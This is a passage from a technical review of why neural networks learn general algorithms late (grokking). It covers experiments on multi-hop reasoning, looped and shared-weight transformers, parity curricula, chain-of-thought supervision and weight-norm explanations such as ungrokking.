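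A recurrent network can avoid the growth by multiplying the elements one after another in k steps, with a fixed number of hidden units. A deeper feedforward network can multiply neighbouring pairs at each layer, which takes about log₂ k layers. Both use k − 1 multiplications but differ in depth, like the chain and the tournament of parity gates.

Marchetti and colleagues construct these solutions for deeper networks but don't prove that gradient descent finds them. They report partial evidence that it does in recurrent networks, where the weights that carry information from one step to the next took on the predicted structure after training. But a recurrent network of this type receives one element per step, so it can't multiply pairs in parallel. The two-layer network can represent neither the sequential nor the pairwise solution. Because the architecture rules out at least one of the two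 solutions in both cases, neither case can show whether training prefers one over the other.

For two-layer networks that start from very small weights, the paper also explains the timing. The loss falls in steps, and at each step the network learns one component of the group (for modular addition, a single frequency). Between steps, inactive neurons slowly align with the next component. The order depends on each component's strength in the numerical code for the group elements, raised to the power k + 1, where k is the number of elements being combined. A frequency twice as strong as another has an eightfold advantage for sums of two numbers and a 64-fold advantage for sums of five.

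For numbers modulo 11, every frequency takes the same number of neurons, so only signal strength can determine the order in which the network learns them. For groups in which the order of multiplication matters, the effects of signal strength and neuron count are harder to separate. If all components are equally strong, the network learns the lower-dimensional ones first, and these also need fewer neurons.

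### Chaining two facts

An ordinary transformer has plenty of layers for the sequential solution to a two-step task. In *Grokked Transformers are Implicit Reasoners*, Wang, Yue and colleagues (2024) trained an eight-layer transformer to combine pairs of facts. From "Barack's wife is Michelle" and "Michelle was born in 1964", it should infer that Barack's wife was born in 1964. Michelle is the bridge entity, the answer to the first part and the subject of the second. The network had to give the final answer without writing out any intermediate steps.

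The training set contained 40,000 artificial facts, 20 for each of 2,000 entities. It also contained a sample of the two-step questions that could be built from 95% of these facts. The other 5% appeared in no two-step question during training. The network could then be tested on new combinations of facts it had seen in other combinations, and on combinations of facts it had seen only individually.

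After about 14,000 steps, the network answered more than 99% of the training questions correctly but at most 9.2% of the new combinations. It approached full accuracy on the new combinations only after around 50 times as many steps. On the facts that had never appeared in a combination, it made no progress even after two million steps.

In the trained network, the lower layers looked up the first fact, and by layer 5 the bridge entity was readable at the position of the first relation ("wife"). The upper layers then used the bridge entity to look up the second fact. Wang and colleagues confirmed this connection by replacing the activity at that point with activity from another question and checking whether the answer changed. *Why Knowing Both Hops Is Not Enough* (2026) also locates the transition between the two lookups at layer 5.

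The two halves of this circuit developed at different times. When the network had just fitted the training data, the bridge entity was already readable, but changing it had little effect on the answer. That effect grew during the long delay, so the network was mainly learning the second step in that period.

The format of the data helps explain this. "Barack's wife" is both a complete question and the start of a longer one, and a transformer that reads from left to right computes the same internal activity for it in both cases, so the single facts train the first step directly. Nothing trains the second step as directly, because the upper layers have to recognise an entity that appears only in the network's internal activity.

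Wang and colleagues attribute the switch to the number of facts each solution must store. With 7.2 two-step training questions for every fact that can appear in them, memorising everything means storing about 314,000 items. The two-step circuit needs at most two copies of the 40,000 single facts, one in the lower layers and one in the upper. Stronger weight decay made the network generalise sooner, as norm preference predicts. A higher ratio of two-step questions to facts also sped up generalisation, and at a ratio of 18, which covers roughly 95% of the possible combinations, there was almost no delay. Enlarging the dataset at a constant ratio did not change how many passes through the data the network needed to generalise.

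But the ratio is also the average number of training questions that use each fact as the second step. Raising it gives the network more practice at that step, which it learns late, so the hard-search explanation predicts the same result.

A preference for low-compute solutions explains this result less well, at least if we measure compute by depth. A direct association between question and answer can skip the intermediate lookup, so the network moved from a shallower solution to a deeper one, even though the shallower one already fit the training data.

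The model could therefore represent and learn the sequential solution for facts that appeared in combinations, and weight decay somewhat favored it. Training gave no such incentive for the other 5% of facts, because the upper layers need their own copy of a fact to use it in the second step, and no training question required a copy of these. The model's failure on these facts shows a missing incentive, not a preference against sequential reasoning.

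### Comparing two facts

Wang and colleagues also trained the network to compare two entities, for example by age. Comparison also requires two facts, but neither depends on the other. The trained network looked up both at the same time in its lower layers and compared them in its upper layers. It needed only one copy of each fact, and it succeeded even with facts that had never appeared in a comparison during training.

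But here too the network generalised late, finding the parallel solution only long after it had fitted the training data. So the delay in two-step questions can't be due only to one lookup having to wait for the other. Both tasks had a large set of answers that the network could memorise, and both required it to build a circuit that retrieves facts before combining them.

### A second look at the delay

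*Is Grokking Worthwhile?* (He, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) repeated the two-step task with the same numbers of entities and facts, but with a transformer that applies the same weights repeatedly. Such a network can use one copy of a fact for either step. It eventually succeeded with facts it had never seen in combination, as Wang and colleagues had found when they shared weights between the lower and upper halves of their network.

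For questions with these facts, training went through three stages. The network fitted its training data by about 100,000 steps. Over the next 200,000 steps, it learned to recover the correct bridge entity in its middle layers. It then learned to use the bridge entity to produce the answer, and this became stable only after a million steps.

He and colleagues then added training questions that paired each held-out fact with an ordinary fact, using the held-out fact as the first step in some questions and the second step in others. With this data, the network solved the test questions within 300,000 steps. Whenever it answered correctly, the correct bridge entity appeared in its middle layers, as in the network that had taken a million steps. Networks before and after grokking also followed the same path for ordinary facts.

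If the network already uses the two-step path for ordinary facts, it spends the remaining 700,000 or more training steps extending that method to facts for which it has little guidance, rather than discovering a new method. Search difficulty can still explain the delay, but the search is for a way to connect those particular facts to the existing circuit. A general preference against two-step computation doesn't explain the delay, because the network was already computing in two steps.

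Wang and colleagues had inferred that their network mostly memorised the two-step questions before it generalised. Both accounts may be right, since one network had separate weights in each layer and the other shared weights across layers. In their paper, He and colleagues limit their conclusions to networks with shared weights.

Another of their experiments shows that test accuracy can rise late, as in grokking, without the network learning the step-by-step solution. This time they added only the questions that used a held-out fact as the second step. When the network answered correctly, the bridge entity did not appear in the middle layers. *Unveiling the Mechanisms of Multi-Hop Reasoning in Transformers via Identity Bridge* (2025) reaches a similar conclusion for standard transformers. A small change to the training data lets them answer two-step questions about facts they have never seen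 in combination, but they tend to use a shortcut instead of working through the steps. The paper proves that the change helps in a simplified model with uniform attention, and finds that GPT-2 behaves much like that model.

Even a network with the intended circuit had not learned a fully general rule. He and colleagues taught their trained networks 2,000 new facts. The networks could often use a new fact straight away as the first step of a two-step question. The part of the circuit that handles the second step had taken longest to learn, and it transferred less well. When a new fact was needed there, the networks found the right bridge entity but then failed, and they needed either another long period of training or many more examples.

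### Sharing weights between layers

Repeating the same weights makes a step-by-step solution easier to learn, because the network has to learn the step only once. In an ordinary transformer, each layer has its own weights and must learn the step separately.

*Shortcut Solutions Learned by Transformers Impair Continual Compositional Reasoning* (Redman, Johnson and Robinson, 2026) compared two language-model architectures, BERT, which has separate weights in each layer, and ALBERT, which uses the same weights in every layer. The task was a chain of short equations. The first equation gives the value of a variable, and each later equation defines a new variable by applying an operation to the previous variable. The equations appeared in random order, so the network also had to work out which came next. In the main experiments, each operation either kept the value or flipped it.

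Both networks had 12 layers and learned to solve their training problems, chains of four equations, perfectly. On the fifth and sixth variables of longer chains, BERT did no better than chance, while ALBERT did much better. In smaller versions with one attention head per layer, ALBERT attended mostly to the preceding equation, as it would if it were solving the equations in order. BERT's later layers attended mainly to a single token in the first equation.

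This is a fairer test than the automata. BERT's twelve layers are more than enough for four steps, so it could have represented the sequential solution. That solution would also have fitted the training data equally well, though training did not reward handling longer chains. BERT still learned a shortcut, as a preference for shallow computation predicts, and two layers were enough for it to solve the training chains. But search difficulty also predicts a shortcut, because to work along the chain BERT would have to learn the same operation in several layers, and each copy is useful only if the others work.

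ALBERT doesn't settle the question, because sharing weights also limits which solutions it can learn. It needed at least four layers to solve chains of four, so it probably couldn't use the two-layer shortcut. Its solution may simply be the one that shared weights allow.

Sharing weights also reduces the number of parameters, but Redman and colleagues think this reduction is unlikely to have mattered. Zhang and colleagues, who introduced the task in 2022, had already found that a narrower BERT with about as many parameters as ALBERT performed no better than chance, even on chains of the training length. But because that network didn't learn the task, we can't infer from it which solution a small BERT would favor. Redman and colleagues also say that they have not confirmed the looping interpretation by intervening in the network.

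Evidence of that kind is stronger for looped transformers, which pass their activity through the same few layers repeatedly. In *Beyond the Training Horizon*, Liang, Jin and Pan (2026) trained two types, each with three layers, to follow a path through a network of artificial facts. Each question gave a starting entity and a list of up to 11 relations. The only training signal was the entity at the end of the path.

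One type ran as many loops as there were tokens in the question. It kept the current entity at a fixed position and applied one relation per loop. On questions with 14 relations, the correct intermediate entity was readable after every step. When Liang and colleagues replaced the stored entity with one from another question, the network applied the next relation in the original question to the new entity.

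They also found a direction in the network's activity that distinguishes relations the network has yet to use from those it has already used. Marking an unused relation as used made the network skip it. In one test, at a step well beyond the training length, this reduced accuracy to 9.4%, and adding the direction back restored it to 93.8%.

The other type was trained with varying numbers of loops and passed the intermediate entities along the list of relations. On questions with 14 relations, replacing the activity at the fifth position changed the final answer to match in 73.4% of cases.

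These networks could represent the sequential solution, and gradient descent reached it although training never rewarded the intermediate steps. A preference for the shallowest possible computation would have favoured combining relations in pairs, which takes fewer rounds. But to merge two relations before knowing the starting entity, a network has to record where every entity would end up, whereas the step-by-step solution has to track only one. The sequential solution is therefore deeper but probably much narrower. Whether it counts as less computation depends on whether computation is measured by depth or by width.

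Both types became unreliable on much longer questions. Small errors in the stored information accumulated, and the networks rarely corrected them. Mozer and colleagues point out that looping doesn't remove the limit on depth, because each new state still needs a later loop than the one before. Liang and colleagues found that on some tasks the networks gave correct answers beyond the training length without representing every intermediate state, so even in an architecture built for repeated steps, a correct answer to a long question doesn't prove that the network went through them.

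## Experiments that make the algorithm easier to find

Knowing which algorithm a network has learned often doesn't explain why it learned it late, because a hard search and a preference for less computation can both make a shortcut appear first. Another approach is to give the network a hint and see whether learning still takes long. If the hint removes the delay without changing the training objective, and the network keeps the algorithm once the hint is gone, then training wasn't biased against the algorithm and the delay was the time needed to find it.

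A hint that adds a term to the loss may work because the new loss favours the algorithm. A hint that stays in place until the end of training may be what keeps the network using the algorithm, since a preference for solutions that need less computation might show up only after the hint is removed. Few experiments avoid both problems.

### Supplying part of the solution

In *What Happens During the Loss Plateau?*, Pulkit Gopalani and Wei Hu tested which part of a small transformer is slow to learn. The input is 16 numbers between 1 and 16. The network has to copy the first number and then add each later number to the one before it, modulo 17. For example, 5, 14, 6 becomes 5, 2, 3. The network has one layer with one attention head, and it trains on 256 new sequences per step without weight decay.

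The network soon copies the first number correctly. It gets most of the other outputs wrong, often by repeating the same number, and the loss barely falls between about step 50 and step 150. Their progress measure is the share of attention that goes to the right inputs:

(sum of |A_ij| over the right pairs of positions) / (sum of |A_ij| over all pairs),

where A_ij is the attention from position i to position j. It rises from near 0 to about 0.8 during training.

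Gopalani and Hu then changed the attention directly. When they multiplied it by 10 at the right positions from the first step, the network learned sooner. Multiplying it by 0.2 or 0.5 kept the network on the plateau for much longer. In another experiment, they froze the embeddings and attention weights from a finished run and trained the other layers from random weights, which removed the plateau. Starting with a trained MLP (the part of a layer that processes each position separately) or with trained embeddings alone did not have this effect. The network therefore spends the plateau mainly learning which inputs to combine, and once it has the right ones, it quickly learns how to combine them.

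The network carries out the same operations with or without these changes, and it is trained without weight decay, which would favour small weights. So neither compute preference nor the usual form of norm preference explains the results well. But training can't change the frozen attention, so the experiment doesn't test whether training would otherwise have preserved it.

Gopalani and Hu leave open why attention is slow to learn. One likely reason is that each input number is nearly useless without the other. Knowing only one of them rules out just one of the 17 possible sums and leaves the other 16 equally likely. This resembles computing a parity with one bit missing.

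A network that hasn't solved the task can also provide a hint. *Let Me Grok for You* (Xu, Ni and colleagues, 2025) first compared ways of representing the numbers in addition modulo 113. When the inputs were sines and cosines of each number, the network fitted the training pairs and generalised at the same time. When they were arbitrary symbols for each number, or general-purpose text embeddings from OpenAI, it grokked. With binary codes, the network improved steadily on addition but still generalised late on multiplication, so a useful representation has to suit the task.

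Their method, GrokTransfer, obtains such a representation from the training data. They train a small network until it partly generalises, then use its embedding as the starting point for a larger network. This nearly removed the delay in modular addition, modular multiplication and the parity of 3 out of 40 bits. With this method, an eight-layer transformer learned addition in about a fifth of the usual time, including the time spent training the small network.

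The small network's contribution is clearer in a simpler task, where the label is the product of two of the 80,000 inputs and there are only 400 training examples. A network with 2,048 hidden units fitted the examples by the fifth epoch but began to generalise only around the 80th. A network with three hidden units can't exceed 75% accuracy, because representing the answer takes four, but its trained weights still pick out the two relevant inputs. Xu, Ni and colleagues prove that a large network built on those weights needs only one gradient step to fit the examples and generalise almost perfectly. Since the small network can't supply the full solution, it must be helping by narrowing the search.

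The larger network receives no information beyond the original training data, and in the experiments it can change the embedding. The result is good evidence that the search is hard, with two reservations. The small network also has a delay, so GrokTransfer moves much of the search to a network that takes less compute to train. GrokTransfer also restricts the larger network's embedding to a product of two smaller matrices, which changes the loss landscape and may make memorising harder. The lazy-to-rich explanation does not seem to be enough here, since grokking persisted after the researchers carefully tuned the size of the initial weights.

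### Hints about the representation

Howe (2026), in *Structure-Specific Representational Priors Causally Control the Grokking Delay*, put the hint into the loss. A one-layer transformer learned addition modulo 97. An extra loss term, called a representational prior, sorted the pairs (a, b) into groups, pulled together the network's internal representations of pairs in the same group and pushed the others apart. In a follow-up with 188 new runs, *What Makes a Representational Prior Work?* (2026), Howe tried two more groupings. Without a hint, all ten networks generalised, after a median of about 20,000 epochs. The results with hints were:

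| Pairs in the same group share | Runs that generalised within 50,000 epochs | Median speed compared with no hint |
|---|---|---|
| The sum a + b (modulo 97) | 22 of 30 | 1.25 times as fast at the highest strength, slower at the others |
| The difference a − b (modulo 97) | 14 of 15 | Slower |
| The same two numbers in either order | 15 of 15 | 2.7 times as fast |
| The same tens for a and the same tens for b | 1 of 15 | – |
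| Nothing (random groups) | 0 of 20 | – |

The network still generalised when pairs were grouped by difference, because that grouping needs the same sines and cosines of a and b as addition, combined with a different sign. Grouping by tens needs features that distinguish large numbers from small ones, which the circular algorithm doesn't use. The features a hint encourages therefore matter more than whether it groups the pairs by the correct answer. The third grouping contains no answers, only the fact that a + b equals b + a.

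However, the failures with tens and random groups are weak evidence about search. While the extra term is active, the network has to satisfy it as well as do the addition, and it can fit random groups only by memorising them. These hints may have prevented generalisation by making the general algorithm a worse solution to the combined objective.

In a more useful test, Howe gave the hint (grouping by sum) for only the first 2,000 epochs. All ten networks generalised, at a median speed 2.7 times that of the same networks without a hint, and most must have done so thousands of epochs after the hint ended. Giving the hint for 2,000 epochs starting at epoch 2,000 produced a smaller speedup of 2.1 times, and when the hint stayed on throughout, only eight of ten networks generalised. The extra term also made the weights two to three times larger than usual, which Howe thinks is why prolonged use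 does harm.

This fits the search explanation, because an early push toward the right features helps the network build the rest of the algorithm under the original objective. But plain training was just as fast when Howe held the weight norm at its best value, so a better start isn't the only way to shorten this delay. All the experiments used the same modulus and training fraction, and most conditions had at most 15 runs.

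### Splitting the search

Several hints for parity work by making partial answers useful, so that the network can find one part at a time.

In *Progressive distillation induces an implicit curriculum*, Panigrahi, Liu and colleagues (2024) made the algorithm easier for a small student network to find by training it on a larger teacher's answers. The task was to compute the parity of 6 bits out of 100. The teacher had 50,000 hidden units, and its accuracy jumped after about 10 million steps. They saved copies of it at the beginning, middle and end of the jump. Each student had 100 hidden units and trained on one copy's answers for a million steps, then on the finished teacher's answers. Only the student that started with the middle copy reached 100% accuracy.

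The half-trained teacher gives worse answers, but they are more useful. During the jump, its answers correlate with each of the six relevant bits separately, and these correlations fade as training continues. The student can therefore pick out relevant bits individually from 100 candidates, whereas the true labels require it to find the right set of six among about 1.2 billion. For d input bits, k relevant ones and a target loss of ε, Panigrahi and colleagues prove that the student needs about

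2^k · d² / ε²

examples, compared with at least d^(k−1) when it learns from the labels alone. Ignoring constants and logarithms, for d = 100, k = 6 and ε = 0.1, that is 64 million compared with 10 billion. The proof assumes large batches, while the experiments used one example at a time.

This experiment meets both conditions. The finished teacher's answers match the true labels, so the second phase is close to ordinary training, and the student still learns the parity. Its success also shows that 100 hidden units are enough to represent the solution. But when a parity is trained on fresh examples, the student has no alternative solution that needs less computation, so the result is little evidence about whether training prefers such solutions. For sentences generated by an artificial grammar, the best checkpoint again came from the middle of the teacher's sharp fall in loss, when the teacher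 relied most on neighbouring words.

The order of the examples can also split the search into smaller parts. *Provable Advantage of Curriculum Learning on Parity Targets with Mixed Inputs* (Abbe, Cornacchia and Lotfi, 2023) uses data in which most strings are uniformly random but a small fraction are mostly +1. In its experiments with 100 bits, each bit of these easier strings is +1 with 99% probability, so about 37% of them contain exactly one −1. The label of such a string is −1 if the position of the −1 is relevant and +1 if it isn't, so each one shows whether a single position matters.

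Networks that saw the examples in random order took longer to learn a five-bit parity as the easier strings became rarer, but networks that trained on the easier strings first, and then on the full mixture, took about the same number of steps regardless. When the easier strings made up half the data, training on them first hurt, presumably because even randomly ordered batches then contained plenty of them.

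The paper proves that, for parities with a fixed number k ≥ 6 of relevant bits, a two-layer network trained with the curriculum needs roughly d steps. Without the curriculum, networks of similar size trained with noisy gradients need at least about d² steps if the easier strings make up less than d⁻⁴ of the data. The proof assumes that the layers are trained separately, but in the experiments they were not.

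Comparing training with and without the curriculum is a particularly clean test because the examples, labels and loss function can be exactly the same in both cases. The strings can be sorted by counting their −1s, without knowing which bits are relevant. However, when the target was a sum of several products, the curriculum mainly helped with the product that had the fewest variables.

Other work suggests that the input distribution matters well beyond parity. *The informativeness of the gradient revisited* (2025) finds that gradients carry little information about any class of functions that are almost pairwise independent, whatever the architecture, unless the inputs are carefully tuned. It also points to attacks on learning with errors, a problem used in cryptography, that can often compute favourable examples from unfavourable ones. In the parity experiments of *Provable Benefit of Curriculum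 in Transformer Tree-Reasoning Post-Training* (2025), fine-tuning took about a million samples without a curriculum, but only about 200 when the problems gradually got deeper or the hints gradually decreased.

*Sometimes less is more* (2026) reports that transformers trained for a fixed 10,000 iterations failed to fit even the training examples when there were very many of them. A larger dataset can therefore seem to delay learning simply because the network sees each example less often.

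### Written intermediate steps

Intermediate labels split the search into smaller parts more directly. In *Transformers Provably Solve Parity Efficiently with Chain of Thought*, Kim and Suzuki (2024) divided the relevant bits into pairs. During training, they supplied the parity of each pair, then of each pair of pairs, and so on up to the final answer. This is a form of chain-of-thought training, in which a model learns to produce intermediate steps before its answer.

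Their largest experiment used 64 bits, of which 32 were relevant. There are about 1.8 × 10¹⁸ ways to choose 32 of the 64 positions, but the tournament consists of 31 two-bit parities. For each one, the network has to find the right pair among at most 4,371 pairs of earlier positions, which makes fewer than 136,000 candidates in total.

The gradient can find the pairs without trying them one by one. The product of the two bits and the intermediate label is +1 in every example for the right pair, but averages close to zero for a wrong pair, with a random error of about 1/√n for n examples. Kim and Suzuki prove that with somewhat more than d² examples, a single gradient step is enough to learn every pair. This requires teacher forcing, in which the network receives the correct earlier results during training when it predicts the next one.

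The network was a single layer that ran repeatedly on its own output. When trained only on the final answer, it ran the layer 31 times, enough for the whole tournament, but stopped improving almost immediately. Using a multilayer transformer instead did not help. With teacher forcing, the same layer learned the task. A preference for less computation is an unlikely explanation for the difference, because both versions could carry out the same algorithm with the same amount of computation.

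A network that trained on the intermediate labels but had to build on its own earlier results became unstable, because its errors carried over to later steps. It learned once the researchers blocked each level of the tournament until the one below it worked. Its loss then fell in several distinct drops, one level at a time. All these runs kept the intermediate labels in the loss until the end, so they don't show whether the network would keep the algorithm without those labels.

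Huang, Wen and colleagues (2025), in *Transformers Provably Learn Chain-of-Thought Reasoning with Length Generalization*, prove a similar result for state tracking. A one-layer transformer learns by gradient descent to write down each new state. At each step it only needs to find the last state it wrote and the next action, then apply the action to that state. The result covers tracking rearrangements of five objects, which a transformer of fixed depth probably can't do in a single pass for sequences of every length. The written steps can therefore do more than guide the search. They also make possible a solution that the network probably couldn't represent otherwise, so faster learning here is not clean evidence that the search was hard.

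How well the learned procedure extends to longer sequences depends on the task. If exactly one action leads from any state to any other, as with addition on a clock, a network trained on short sequences can handle much longer ones. If many actions have the same effect on the current state, irrelevant steps draw attention away from the right one, and the network is proven to work only up to a fixed multiple of the training length. Huang and colleagues show that the network can extend this range by training on its own solutions and doubling the length each round.

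### Removing a competing heuristic

Removing a heuristic can also shorten a delay. In *The Evolution of Statistical Induction Heads* (2024), Ezra Edelman and colleagues trained small transformers on sequences in which each symbol depends on the one before it. The probabilities changed from one sequence to the next, so the network had to infer them from each sequence. The best method is to find earlier occurrences of the current symbol and count what followed. Attention heads that do this are called statistical induction heads. A simpler heuristic is to count how often each symbol appears in the sequence.

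The networks first guessed uniformly, then used the overall counts, and later switched abruptly to the better method. To test whether relying on the counts caused part of the delay, the researchers used sequences in which every symbol is equally common in the long run. For example, if A is followed by B 90% of the time and B by A 90% of the time, each makes up half of a long sequence. The overall counts don't help predict the next symbol, but the previous symbol still predicts it with 90% accuracy. The networks learned the better method sooner on these sequences.

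Lack of incentive can explain this, since the heuristic leaves a weaker gradient for building the induction head. Compute preference could also explain it, since the change removes a solution that takes little computation. The explanations differ in what they predict if the network learns the better method and then trains on sequences of independent symbols, for which the overall counts are sufficient. Compute preference predicts a gradual return to counting, and lack of incentive does not.

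In Gregor Bachmann and Vaishnavh Nagarajan's *The Pitfalls of Next-Token Prediction* (2024), an easy cue removes almost all of the signal for planning. The network receives a graph with several arms extending from a central point and must write out the path from the centre to the end of one particular arm. Only the first step is difficult, because it requires choosing the right arm. During training, the network is given the correct earlier points on the path, so it can find each later point by looking up which one comes next.

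Once the network has learned this lookup, only the first step provides any signal for learning to plan, and the trained networks chose an arm at random. The later points would also help if the earlier ones were hidden, because predicting the third point without seeing the second requires working out which arm to take. Some models learned the task when Bachmann and Nagarajan hid the earlier points during training. Reversing the path also made the task easy, because going back from the end of an arm involves no choice.

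The lookup can't choose the arm, so it isn't a way to solve the planning problem with less computation. With two arms, the network's loss on the first step stays at about 0.69, the same as for a coin toss. A better choice would still lower the loss, but training gives the network too little guidance to find one. Arvid Frydenlund's follow-up, *Language Models, Graph Searching, and Supervision Adulteration* (2025), shows that the same kind of model can solve the task with different supervision. It also attributes part of the difficulty to the single choice, which can't be broken into smaller ones. On that account, lack of incentive and search difficulty both contribute.

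### Withdrawing the hint

Tsilivis, Joshi and colleagues (2026), in *Learning through Internalization*, trained networks with intermediate steps and then removed those steps. In one experiment, the target was the parity of 12 bits out of 25, with 10% of the labels flipped. Besides the 25 bits, a two-layer network received the parity of the first relevant bit, of the first two, and so on up to the first eleven. The researchers then replaced these extra inputs with zeros, one by one, until only the original 25 bits were left. The network learned the parity and could still compute it without the extra inputs, whereas direct training on the same task failed.

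Each stage requires only a small search. For example, a network that can already compute the parity of the first five relevant bits needs to find just one more bit to compute the parity of six. Tsilivis and colleagues prove that a simplified one-layer transformer can learn a parity in polynomial time with a similar curriculum that removes the written steps. Training on a random mixture of the stages also worked in the experiments, so their exact order may not matter much.

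The researchers then applied the method to finite automata, for which several solutions can fit the training data. Four-layer transformers had to give the final state after 15, 20 or 25 inputs. Direct training failed, but training with every intermediate state written out succeeded. When the researchers gradually removed the written states, many networks learned to give the final state immediately, with more than 95% accuracy on inputs like those in training.

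But the networks often did not keep the step-by-step algorithm. While they still wrote out every state, they also did well on inputs with unusually large or small sums, but their accuracy on such inputs fell as the written states disappeared, as one would expect if they were switching to a shortcut. This alone isn't evidence of a preference for shallow computation, because four layers are too few to run the step-by-step algorithm without the written states.

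Counting modulo 11 or 13 was harder to learn this way than counting modulo 14, 15 or 16. Tsilivis and colleagues suggest that networks can count modulo 14, for example, by counting modulo 2 and modulo 7 separately, which takes fewer hidden units. If so, the smaller solution may also be easier to find, and the result doesn't separate difficulty of search from a preference for less computation. The explanation is incomplete, because 16 can't be split this way and was still easier than 13.

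Networks with 25 layers should have been able to compute each of the 25 steps in a separate layer, but they succeeded less often than wide four-layer networks with roughly the same total number of weights. A preference for shallow computation doesn't easily explain this, because a deep network could still learn a shallow shortcut and leave its other layers nearly unused. The deeper networks may have been harder to train, or too narrow for either solution.

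## Experiments that change which solution training favours

Giving a network a hint tests whether part of the search was delaying it, but not which solution training favours when both are available. To test that, researchers can take a network that already has the general algorithm, or one that has learned two solutions, and keep training it. If the algorithm came late only because it was hard to find, the network should keep it. If training favours the other solution, the network should shift towards that one, and removing the cause of the preference should stop the shift.

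### Large outputs from small weights

Varma and colleagues give the most detailed account of such a preference. Even after a network gets every training answer right, larger output scores still lower its loss, while weight decay shrinks the weights that produce them. They call a circuit efficient if it produces large scores from a small weight norm. Strengthening an efficient circuit lowers the loss more for the same increase in weight norm, so that circuit should eventually dominate the network's answers.

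In their account, grokking requires a general circuit that is more efficient than the memorising one but slower to learn. Their simulation uses a lookup table for each circuit to show how efficiency determines the weight each circuit gets. Each table gives one answer a score of 1 and all others 0. On training inputs, both tables give the 1 to the correct answer. On test inputs, the general table still does, but the memorising table gives it to a wrong answer. The model multiplies the tables by weights w_G and w_M and adds them, so the correct answer scores w_G + w_M on a training input. On a test input, the correct answer scores w_G and the memorising table's wrong answer scores w_M.

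The training error therefore depends only on the sum of the two weights, while the penalty for weight size also depends on how the sum is divided. It is proportional to

P_G² · w_G^(2/κ) + P_M² · w_M^(2/κ),

where P_G and P_M are the norms that the two circuits need to produce a score of 1, and κ describes how quickly a circuit's output grows as its weights are scaled up. The simulation uses P_G = 1, P_M = 2 and κ = 1.2. Suppose the two weights add up to 9. The penalty is then about 156 for memorising alone, 39 for the general table alone, and 36 for a mixture of eight parts general to one part memorising. That mixture is the cheapest. Varma and colleagues prove that, for κ below 2, the best weights are proportional to P^(−2κ/(2−κ)). Here the exponent is −3, so halving the norm a circuit needs multiplies its weight by eight. For κ of 2 or more, the most efficient circuit gets everything.

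To make the general table slow to learn, the simulation represents each weight as the product of two numbers, so the gradient on each number is proportional to the other. The first number starts at 0 for both tables, and the second starts at 1 for the memorising table and 0.005 for the general one. The general table's weight therefore grows 40,000 times more slowly at first, and becomes noticeable only around step 2,500. Varma and colleagues leave open why real networks learn the general circuit slowly, and a hard search is one possible explanation.

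A circuit can be more efficient in this sense while doing more computation. A circuit with 1,000 weights of 0.01 has a norm of about 0.32, while a circuit with a single weight of 1 has a norm of 1. Weight decay penalises the first circuit less, although that circuit takes 1,000 times as many multiplications.

### The critical dataset size

Varma and colleagues argue that the general circuit's efficiency advantage depends on the amount of training data. A general algorithm already gets each new training example right, so it doesn't have to change, while a memorising circuit needs a larger weight norm to store the example. Memorising should therefore need the smaller norm when there are few examples, and the general algorithm should when there are many. The two are equally efficient at a critical dataset size in between.

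They checked this on addition modulo 113. To get networks that only memorise, they trained on random labels. To get networks that only generalise, they trained on large datasets and kept the networks whose output came almost entirely from the trigonometric algorithm. As the dataset grew, the memorising networks needed a larger weight norm to reach the same score, while the generalising networks needed the same norm at every size. Results for both kinds varied considerably between random seeds.

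The theory predicts that stronger weight decay will affect how long grokking takes but not the critical size, because it increases the penalty on both circuits without changing which one has the smaller penalty.

To test this, Varma and colleagues took networks that had learned addition from all 12,769 pairs and continued training them on subsets of 390 to 1,494 pairs. With small enough subsets, test accuracy fell from 100% to nearly zero while training accuracy stayed perfect, an effect they call ungrokking. The drop happened over a narrow range of subset sizes, and the curves for different strengths of weight decay almost coincided. Results were similar on nine other tasks, and for most of them the threshold again didn't depend on weight decay.

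Search difficulty alone can't explain ungrokking, because these networks had already found the algorithm, and it still fitted every remaining example. A preference for small weight norms predicts that the networks would lose the algorithm. A preference for less computation might also explain this, since storing a few hundred sums might use fewer active parts of the network than the trigonometric algorithm does, but nobody measured that.

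Near the critical size, the two circuits should be about equally strong, and test accuracy might then rise late but only partway. Varma and colleagues call this semi-grokking. They looked for it in 200 runs, using ten seeds for each of 20 dataset sizes between 1,500 and 2,050 pairs, slightly above their estimate of the critical size. At least six runs clearly showed it, including one that ended at 83% test accuracy. Another run, with 1,532 pairs, reached 55% after about 8 million epochs, stayed there for 10 million more, and then rose to 100%. They suspect that gradient descent first found one general circuit and later a more efficient one.

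The threshold also depends on where training starts. Networks that started with the algorithm still had about 70% test accuracy after training on 800 to 1,000 pairs, while a network that started from random weights needed about 2,000 pairs to reach the same accuracy. The starting point wouldn't matter if the final preference alone decided the outcome. The networks that started with the algorithm also always ended with a lower training loss than those that started from random weights. So training from scratch missed a solution that was better by its own objective, which is good evidence that search matters here as well as norm.

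### Other explanations of the threshold

*Misalignment of Low-Loss Regions Causes Grokking* (2026) notes that several groups have argued for a minimum training-set size, but weight norm isn't the only possible reason for one. *Beyond Progress Measures* (2025) derives a ceiling on test accuracy from how well the training pairs cover the table. In its analysis, a network can answer a new pair correctly only by imitating training pairs that are close enough, so a sparse training set can leave some answers out of reach. This would also produce a threshold that doesn't depend on weight decay, with partial accuracy near it. Coverage explains ungrokking less well, because a network that has already learned the full algorithm no longer needs the information in the removed examples, so something else must cause it to lose the algorithm.

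In *When Data Falls Short*, Singh, Belilovsky and Aljundi (2025) report grokking below the critical size. They trained a teacher network on addition modulo 113, then used its outputs to help train a student on addition modulo 107. When trained on 20% of the possible pairs, students without the teacher did not generalise within 30,000 iterations. Students with the teacher generalised quickly, even without weight decay, and their weight norms grew, as in Prieto and colleagues' networks.

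But the paper puts the critical size at about 25% of the table, while Varma and colleagues estimate it at below 12%. Their theory therefore implies that a network with 20% of the pairs should generalise eventually, and some of their own runs took millions of epochs. The experiment shows that a teacher can greatly shorten the delay, but it doesn't test what happens when memorising is the more efficient solution. The teacher also adds a term to the loss, so training no longer selects between the two solutions under the original objective.

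### Holding the weight norm fixed

In experiments that vary the strength of weight decay, it affects when networks generalise. In *The Geometry of Multi-Task Grokking* (2026), networks that learned modular addition and multiplication together took about 13,000 steps to generalise at a weight decay of 1.0 and about 98,000 at 0.1, and never generalised without it. *Physics-Inspired Optimizers beyond the Edge of Stability* (2026) reports that all 15 networks trained with weight decay generalised within 22,000 steps, while networks trained without it still had about 26% test accuracy after 50,000. Such failures are ambiguous, because rounding errors can also stop learning when there is no weight decay.

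The same paper provides some evidence on a rival explanation, that sudden spikes in the training loss trigger grokking. Networks with larger spikes before grokking tended to generalise later, not earlier. The correlation is weak, though, and arises partly because networks that take longer to generalise have more time for a large spike to occur.

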